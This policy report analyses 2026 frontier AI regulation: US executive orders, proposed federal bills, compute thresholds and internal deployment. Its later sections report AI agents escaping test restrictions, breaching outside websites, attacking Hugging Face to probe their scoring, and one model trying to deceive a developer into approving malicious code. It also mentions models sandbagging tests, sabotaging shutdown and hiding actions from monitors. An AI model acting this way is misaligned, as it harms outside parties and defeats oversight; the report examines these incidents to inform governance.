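Each of these federal measures against state AI laws has a legal weakness. To win in court, the government has to show that a state law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The argument that a state law reaches too far beyond the state's borders became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. Congress controls federal spending, so a state can challenge a grant condition that Congress did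 not authorise. No statute clearly gives either regulator authority over AI developers' safety practices.

The Justice Department announced its task force on 9 January 2026, within the 30 days the order allowed. It then joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law, as Pillsbury (2026) reports. That law covers discrimination by software that makes decisions about people, so a victory would have little effect on SB 53. In November the department moved the task force's work into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which also coordinates criminal cases and advises on legislation, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

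Trump's order did not stop states from regulating AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and Illinois added compulsory audits in July. The order may have discouraged smaller states that depend on broadband money from introducing bills, but this would be hard to detect.

Supporters of pre-emption have a good point about duplicated paperwork, and Congress often sets national rules for products sold in every state. But the December order was an odd way to replace state laws with national rules, because there was no federal standard for frontier safety. If the lawsuits had succeeded, developers would have been left without any such rules.

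### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The administration became more cautious after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and offered it first to selected partners, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. On 11 May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) praised reported plans to screen such models and urged the president to go beyond "voluntary, developer-led oversight".

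Trump was due to sign an order that month but cancelled at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several prominent technology executives had objected. The version he signed on 2 June shortened the government's early access from 90 days to 30, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

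The White House order applies to "covered frontier models", which officials identify by their capability in cyber operations. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the design of a classified test, with advice from the Commerce Department and others. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA has extensive expertise in hacking but much less experience explaining its decisions in public.

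A developer training a model that it expects to be good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose some of those partners together, and might pick a bank or an electricity company that needs time to repair its systems. The model goes on general sale only after that.

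The order counts the 30 days of government access back from a model's release to partners, although news reports often count from public release. Partners get the model before the public, so officials could see it well over a month before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would be within the terms of the order.

Every step depends on the developer's consent. The order does not specify what officials should do if they find something alarming, and it gives them no power to delay a release. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, though Congress could still create such a requirement by statute.

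The test covers only cyber capability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI can examine such a model under its separate agreements, which are also voluntary.

### Were the deadlines met?

The order set two deadlines, 2 July and 1 August 2026.

| Due | Task | Lead | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Strengthen the cyber defence of military and national security systems | Department of War; Committee on National Security Systems | No outcome reported |
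| 2 July | Issue directives and guidance to protect civilian agencies | CISA | Several agencies issued binding guidance |
| 2 July | Form a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws | Treasury | Lawyers still described it as a future step in August |
| 2 July | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | Office of Management and Budget | No outcome reported |
| 1 August | Build the classified test and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | An official says the framework was finished on time |
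| 1 August | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | No outcome reported |

The claim that the Trump administration has finalized its AI framework comes from an unnamed White House official, whom several outlets quoted on 3 and 4 August. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the official gave no details. The Next Web reported that the framework is unclassified but unpublished, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

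Under the order, officials were to design the framework "with AI developers", but accounts differ on whether they did. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the briefing. Both accounts may be right if officials showed the companies an early draft and then finished the text without them.

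By 10 September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, asked the White House to publish it. Companies need not say whether they took part, and nobody has to release the results, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". So the government probably met its main deadline, but outsiders cannot check what it finished. A company that was not at the briefing would struggle to decide whether to join.

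### Compulsion by other means

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration used export-control powers, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said it could not verify users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it switched off both models for everyone. More than 100 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the restrictions four days later, although Mythos stayed limited for organisations outside the United States, according to Slaughter and May.

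The episode shows that the federal government can take a frontier model off the market within a day or so without any AI law. Export law is poorly suited to this purpose because it governs who receives a technology, and a safeguard that fails for a foreign user also fails for an American one. It gives officials no standard for how safe a model should be, and there was no published threshold that Anthropic could have checked beforehand.

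The export directive also makes participation less voluntary for the next developer. In the bargaining model of Segerson and Miceli, a company accepts voluntary measures when they cost less than the mandatory measures it expects if it refuses. The June order said its terms could not be used to create a licensing requirement, which should have weakened the threat of compulsion. The export directive restored that threat in the form of a sudden suspension, which a developer has less reason to fear if it shows its model to the NSA in advance. Ropes & Gray foresaw "mandatory implications" on other grounds, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) says participation may become an industry norm.

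### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) names the other leaders as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Department of War and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. They must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by 1 February 2027.

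Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards to the government. Such a requirement would restore a reporting duty of the kind Trump revoked in 2025, though it would cover incidents instead of training runs.

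The force can recommend such a duty but cannot create one. Clayton expects governance to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the way financial regulators supervise risk. But the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve can also punish the firms they talk to. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the force has no durable strategy backed by Congress. Because it is an executive body, the next president can dissolve it, just as a new president could revoke the 2023 order.

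### Four proposals for binding law

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored the most developed bill. In June 2026 they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over this idea. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft could displace the states' frontier laws, and that it would also have established CAISI in statute, so a later president could not simply abolish it. In July the two sponsors turned the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

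| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for companies that spend heavily on AI | Very large models from companies that earn over $500 million or spend over $1 billion a year on AI | AI systems developed with over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | Anyone building superintelligence; advanced AI development during a pause |
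| Duties | Report on models and incidents; larger developers publish a framework and undergo audits | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, admit outside evaluators | Keep the ability to shut a system down; report incidents within 15 days | Do not develop or deploy superintelligence |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Homeland security secretary, after an incident | Permanent ban, plus a pause until a new regulator has rules |
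| Effect on state law | Blocks state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects | No clause displacing state AI laws | None reported |
| Status in November 2026 | In House committee | Private draft shared with members of Congress | In House committee | Introduced in both chambers |

The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developers. Every developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must let a licensed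 verification organisation assess it continuously.

The licensed organisation would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* contrasts this with the middle tier's audits, which check only whether a company complies with its framework. Judging adequacy addresses the gap in the Illinois law, which lets a company pass even if it promises very little. Commerce would also limit how little middle-tier companies could promise, by setting minimum requirements for frameworks. But there is no agreed way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of mass death, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about whether safeguards are adequate.

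If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only if the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that defied the order could be fined $10 million per violation per day. Fines for ordinary violations would be up to $1 million each per day, so a developer could be fined about $30 million for a report a month late, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

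All this depends on a new under secretary of commerce, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules while preparing to license verifiers and read incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would do this work.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft from Anthropic with similar duties but a narrower power to stop a model. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a disaster was foreseeable and close. The disaster would have to be on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, with over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people dead or seriously hurt, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal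 agency could suspend a model.

That last provision would probably have prevented the export directive of June 2026. Anthropic received that directive, so it has an interest in sending such decisions to a judge, though any developer would want a hearing before the government switched off its main product. Going to court also takes time, and even a two-day hearing could be too long if an agent were already copying itself to other computers.

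Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act at covering companies that spend heavily on research but have little revenue. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would fall under the draft because of its spending alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would stay in the lowest tier, which requires neither a framework nor an audit, until it had $50 million in revenue.

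Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, wrote the shortest of the three regulatory proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a system, cut off a particular user or shut the system down entirely. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day.

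Under the bill, the secretary could act only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow an order beforehand. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into outside systems in July were being tested, so a developer could claim the exemption in a similar case. The government could reply that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment. Congress could easily settle this by rewording the definition. Like California's proposed shutdown orders, the secretary's orders would not affect downloaded copies.

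The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

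*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say that models on sale in 2026 already meet that test, so a court might have to decide whether the law bans a hypothetical future machine or products that millions of people use. The pause has no end date, so a president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by failing to staff the regulator, and a president who opposed the pause could end it by approving weak rules.

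### Why developers ask for federal rules

Companies that opposed SB 1047 in 2024 were asking Congress for legislation two years later. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, and Anthropic published the framework behind its draft bill the same month.

AI developers have several plausible reasons to want a federal statute. One national rule is cheaper to follow than many state rules, and it binds competitors that would otherwise save money by doing less. A statute could also replace surprise interventions with a known procedure. Finally, it could protect companies that want to slow down together, since competitors who privately agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If a statute required the delay, companies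 would not need to agree on it with their rivals.

Critics focus on pre-emption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, calls the real hazard "a sequencing one". Congress can displace state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but the tests, measures of loss of control and trained assessors meant to replace those laws do not exist yet and would take years to develop. In the meantime, developers could have neither state nor federal duties.

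California's timetable for its registry of AI auditors allows about 14 months from signature to the end of the main work, which suggests how long the gap could be. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in July 2027 and Commerce licensed verifiers at the same pace, the verifiers would start work in the autumn of 2028. California could not impose its own independent verification in the meantime. Some federal duties could begin sooner, because the middle tier's auditors need no licence. Trahan's summary gives no date for pre-emption to start. The sponsors could largely close the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty applies.

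A company could also want a federal law because it expects worse from the states. Suppose a federal law would cost a developer 40 a year. Without one, states are equally likely to adopt strict rules costing 100 or looser rules costing 20. The expected cost of state rules is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, so the developer gains by campaigning for the federal law, even if it would prefer no law at all. California's November 2026 proposals for baseline standards and shutdown orders make strict state rules more likely, which makes a federal law more attractive to developers.

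The requests may still be sincere. Anthropic supported SB 53 when other developers lobbied against it. A better test of motive would be a federal bill that set a minimum and let states go further. Such a bill would still bind competitors and create a national procedure. A developer that wanted those things should accept it, though it might object to the paperwork, while one that mainly wanted to avoid California's rules would oppose it. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft takes this approach.

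### What the elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* gives an early count of at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, with 27 races undecided. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed when the new one meets in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

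A Democratic majority can hold hearings, demand documents from companies and officials, and decide which bills reach a vote. But it cannot pass a frontier AI law alone, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. On the early count, Democrats would need six Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all of them vote. Even if Democrats had won every undecided race, they would have been 11 votes short of an override in the Senate and 13 short in the House.

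Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the poll grouped the two together, it is hard to tell how many of these voters care about dangerous models. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill dealing partly with data centres' energy costs, which is further than any frontier safety bill has got.

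The new majority is also divided on AI policy. Some Democrats support the FRONTIER Act, while others want to ban superintelligence or stop AI systems from designing more capable ones. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat and will be able to vote on whether Congress overrides that law. He wants federal safety standards that independent bodies verify.

The proposals overlap most on incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft, the Kill Switch Act and a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, all require it. The Super Intelligence Force is also considering it, and its report is due about four weeks after the new Congress meets. If the force recommends mandatory reporting, a short bill on that subject alone would be more likely to get Trump's signature than any of the four larger proposals. Such a bill could also leave state laws in place, so Congress would not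 have to argue over pre-empting them.

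## How progress and incidents overtake planned rules

Frontier AI laws usually give companies time to prepare, and developers keep building better models in the meantime. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, but the audits it requires start on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months later. The first audits will probably cover models that did not exist when the legislature voted.

### How far models advance during the wait

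METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures AI progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long.

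Estimates of the pace depend on the period and the measure. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from Britain's AISI, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives roughly four months.

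If the length of task the best model can do doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in the 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of its audits. If the best model could do a 16-hour task at signing, its successor could do one of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, when the audits begin. The table applies three doubling rates to this wait and three others.

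| Wait | Length | Growth in task length, doubling every 196 days | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: signature to start of SB 53 | 3 months | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 2-fold |
| New York: signature to start of the RAISE Act | 12 months | 3.6-fold | 8-fold | 17-fold |
| Illinois: signature to first audits | 18 months | 7-fold | 23-fold | About 70-fold |
| EU: AI Act in force to first fines for general-purpose models | 24 months | 13-fold | 64-fold | About 300-fold |

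METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks do not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The Illinois calculation starts at that limit, so its 360-hour figure is an extrapolation that nobody can yet test. A model also does not become more dangerous in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. A model that can do nine weeks of routine programming may still be unable to guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

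How much a delay matters depends on what the rule requires. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which the company can update before 2028, so this duty should go out of date slowly. A rule that named particular test tasks in 2026 could be useless by 2028, because every leading model might solve them all. Such details can also take years to write. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023 and published the reference to the first harmonised one 41 months later, on 14 October 2026, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). That standard covers quality management, which changes more slowly than tests of dangerous skills.

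### Compute thresholds catch more models each year

A compute threshold goes out of date even if everyone meets their deadlines. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that training compute grows four to five times a year. At fivefold growth, the largest training runs go from 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, to 10^26 FLOP in log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. By then, a model at the threshold that was once among the largest has a tenth of the training compute of the largest, and in under three years it has a hundredth.

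In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast how many will do so by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York, Illinois, South Korea) | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The researchers first projected the total computation that the AI industry will use, with a median growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. They got that rate by combining two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and giving the lower one three times the weight, a choice they acknowledge is subjective. They then assumed that 40% of the computation would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided that share between large and small models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

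The forecast does not show how many models the EU will regulate. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, and the Act may not cover image and video generators. But companies that modify someone else's model could add to the total, and the database behind the forecast leaves out many less prominent models.

The median forecast implies about three new models above the EU's threshold every month from April 2025, and more in later years. An office with a few dozen safety specialists would have to read reports on models far behind the best ones, leaving less time for frontier models.

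Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the 10^26 threshold was meant to rise over time so that it affected only a small number of systems. He thought training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, two thousand times the threshold. Neither the EU nor California has raised its threshold so far.

Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would keep the workload steady, but a model would escape supervision once someone trained another with a run more than ten times larger, even though the older model would be as dangerous as before. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' largest runs, which companies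 often keep secret.

### Capability gained with less training

Developers can also make a better model with less training compute, in which case a fixed compute threshold catches too few models. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI did this with GPT-5, though OpenAI does not publish its training compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 within six months of GPT-4.5 and got more from it by putting more effort into refinement after the initial training. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, which would make GPT-5 an exception to the upward trend.

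As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold can stop covering models of a given capability. If developers halve the computation needed for a given skill every year, California's law would cover a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 but not an equally capable model trained with 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027. Belfield named algorithmic improvements among the developments that would weaken his case for regulating by compute.

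The EU can partly correct both errors. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities justify this, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model should not be classified this way. California's law has no equivalent, so it will not cover a very capable model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP until legislators change the definition.

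### Models that only their developers use

Many frontier AI duties start when a company releases a model, but developers often use their best models internally first. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why this can be riskier than public use. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

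In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, so the exact figure is uncertain.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that never leaves its developer. The Act's rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market, which a company does not do if it keeps the model to itself. Kwon and Casper suggest that the Act could still apply, because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its recitals treats a model as being on the market once the developer builds it into such a system. Most internal models would qualify, since they usually need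 tools and connections to be useful. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act and cannot create a duty by itself.

Even if courts accept it, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to learn little about these models. The EU code requires the detailed Model Report when a company places a model on the market. If the company keeps the model internal, officials would mainly see the company's general safety framework and any serious incident reports.

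New York has copied California's requirement for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Both states also require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Companies decide which changes to a model are important enough to disclose.

For example, a developer might assess an internal model in January, then train it on the company's own code every day in February while giving it access to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable than in January, although no single change looked important. The state might learn this from the next quarterly summary, but only if the company chose to describe the improvement, because neither law requires it to include its test data.

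New York also makes large developers register every two years. Officials therefore know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with drugs, where companies must submit their trial plans before testing. Officials overseeing AI could ask for similar access, though a rule that treated every internal experiment as a release would slow useful research, including safety research.

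### Agents that act during tests

The best-known incidents of 2026 happened while developers were training or testing models.

In June, a prototype OpenAI model got past its restrictions during training and entered part of an Australian government health website that held private files. The site included the Medicare statistics portal, according to Piper Alderman. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day.

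Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The first break-in happened in April (Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

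AISI also had an incident during its own cyber evaluations. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI's security staff contained the incident within about an hour and published a report a week later.

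Rules that treat testing purely as a precaution overlook the risks of the tests themselves, as these events show. Regulators want developers to test for hacking skills, and a realistic test gives an agent the tools and a reason to hack. More compulsory testing could therefore cause more escapes unless rules also cover how testers contain the agents. A containment duty that applied only to developers would not have covered the AISI incident, because a government body ran that test.

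The law on reporting such incidents is also unsettled. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but might not require developers to report future incidents. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach. Another developer might not report an incident, relying on the Act's exemption for research and testing.

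A short reporting deadline would not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began, so even a 72-hour deadline starting on 20 July would have produced a report only on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face announced the attack.

### What governments announced and what became binding

Governments reacted to the incidents within weeks, mostly with announcements. By 4 September, British ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). By October, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026).

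In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force called on companies to disclose incidents immediately. A week later, on 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling significant actions that an agent takes without instruction. The practices cover training and evaluation, where most rules are weakest, but Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin notes that they are voluntary.

| Jurisdiction | Announced or proposed after the July incidents | New safety duty on frontier developers in force by early December 2026 |
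|---|---|---|
| European Union | Questions to companies; a renewed push for a global pact | None; enforcement powers began in August under the 2024 timetable |
| United States (federal) | Company accord; call for immediate disclosure; ten incident practices | None |
| California | Lawsuit against OpenAI; proposals for state standards and shutdown orders | None; new laws on auditors do not oblige developers to hire one |
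| United Kingdom | Possible access restrictions; work on near misses; a clause in a cyber bill | None; details await secondary legislation |
| Australia | Mandatory duties and a regulator | None |
| Japan | Draft amendment with reporting duties and penalties | None |
| South Korea | Task force on superintelligence | None; earlier duties remain without fines |
| China | Legislation covering a model's whole life; export controls | None on safety; companies must register some exports |

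The incidents did not cause everything in the middle column. China's export controls, for example, also serve its competition with the United States. But the right-hand column suggests that governments can act quickly only with powers they already have. The Commission sent its first questions three weeks after its enforcement powers began, and California sued OpenAI under older laws.

Australia announced its plan about two months after learning of the breach. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including recommendations to consider compulsory reporting with deadlines and to explore protections for people who report near misses. Piper Alderman points out that the announcement did not limit how officials may use the information in incident reports. This omission could limit how much the government learns, because companies have a reason to report as little as possible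 if they expect their reports to be used as evidence against them.

### Adjustable thresholds and scheduled reviews

A legislature can let officials update a rule without a new law. The European Commission, for example, can change the EU's compute threshold by delegated act. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training runs more than double in the six months that legislators may take to object, so the Commission would have to set a threshold that allows for future growth. Bommasani and colleagues advise letting officials replace the metric as well, which would help when compute no longer predicts capability.

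This flexibility makes planning harder for companies. If the Commission lowered the threshold during a training run, a developer that started below it could finish above it. A transition period would protect that developer but would also delay the update. The Commission could easily leave the power unused, since raising the threshold after a serious incident would look careless and lowering it would bring complaints from newly covered companies.

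Scheduled reviews create less uncertainty because companies know when a change may come. But California's yearly review of its definitions will achieve nothing if legislators ignore the recommendations. A year is also a long time at the current pace of progress. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold between reviews. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes reviewing reporting rules at least once a year and adding an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk.

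### Triggers set in advance

Governments and companies can also agree beforehand that stricter safeguards will apply once a model reaches a certain capability. Mehta borrows the idea from bank regulation, which requires banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. Developers with riskier internal models would have to isolate them more strictly, deploy them more slowly or accept more independent audits. He proposes estimating one part of the risk with a simple formula:

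ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A measures how independently the model can act, and R measures how many systems and people it can reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with C = 2 × 10^26, A = 0.5 and R = 0.1 would score 10^25. If its developer connected it to ten times as many systems, R would rise to 1 and the score to 10^26, even though the model had not changed. This score improves on a threshold that counts only training compute.

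The Hugging Face attack shows how the formula could fail. An agent in a sealed test environment has an R close to zero, so it appears nearly harmless until it gets out. Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum R for very capable models and recalculating the score whenever a model's reach changes. But the recalculation depends on someone noticing the change, and OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its agents until a week after it ended.

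Mehta would therefore add immediate triggers. If a model crossed an agreed danger threshold in a test, its safeguards would tighten at once. The developer would know the consequences in advance but not when they would apply, which would make it hard to promise customers a launch. The trigger would also fail if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. Researchers have shown that some models can do this.

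The federal government's classified cyber test gives companies even less certainty. According to Wright, the framework also exempts models with downloadable weights, though officials have suggested it may cover them once they reach frontier-level capabilities. By then, people could already have copied the first model to reach that level.

### Duties on companies

A rule can apply to a company because of its size or role, regardless of which models it is working on. SB 53 does this in part through its revenue threshold. Mehta proposes a category of "systemically important" AI institutions, modelled on the banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. Such a company would have to monitor all its advanced models, including internal ones and agents still being tested, so officials would not have to decide when an experiment became a release.

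Under this approach, companies would be fairly sure whether they are covered, especially if the test is revenue, which their accountants already calculate. They would be less sure what they have to do, because a duty broad enough to cover every model has to leave out many details.

A small company with an unusually dangerous model could still escape the rule. Officials could cover it by designating companies individually, but the list would be open to political pressure. American financial regulators tightened their approach to designating important institutions in 2023, and in 2026 they proposed to reverse part of that change.

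### Emergency powers

An emergency power lets officials act before they finish writing detailed rules. The June 2026 export directive against Anthropic showed how quickly officials can act and how little warning a company may get. The powers British ministers are exploring would raise the same problem unless Parliament defined the danger that justified using them.

Clear conditions, a short time limit and a quick court hearing would reduce that uncertainty. They would also make it easier for a company to challenge officials who use the power for political reasons, though they would not prevent such use. Officials could instead hesitate too long to use it, because switching off a model that hospitals or banks rely on could do serious harm.

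Emergency powers also depend on officials hearing about the danger in time. A model entered the Australian government's health website in June, but OpenAI did not tell the government about the breach until September. Even with the power to shut down the model, the government could not have acted in time.
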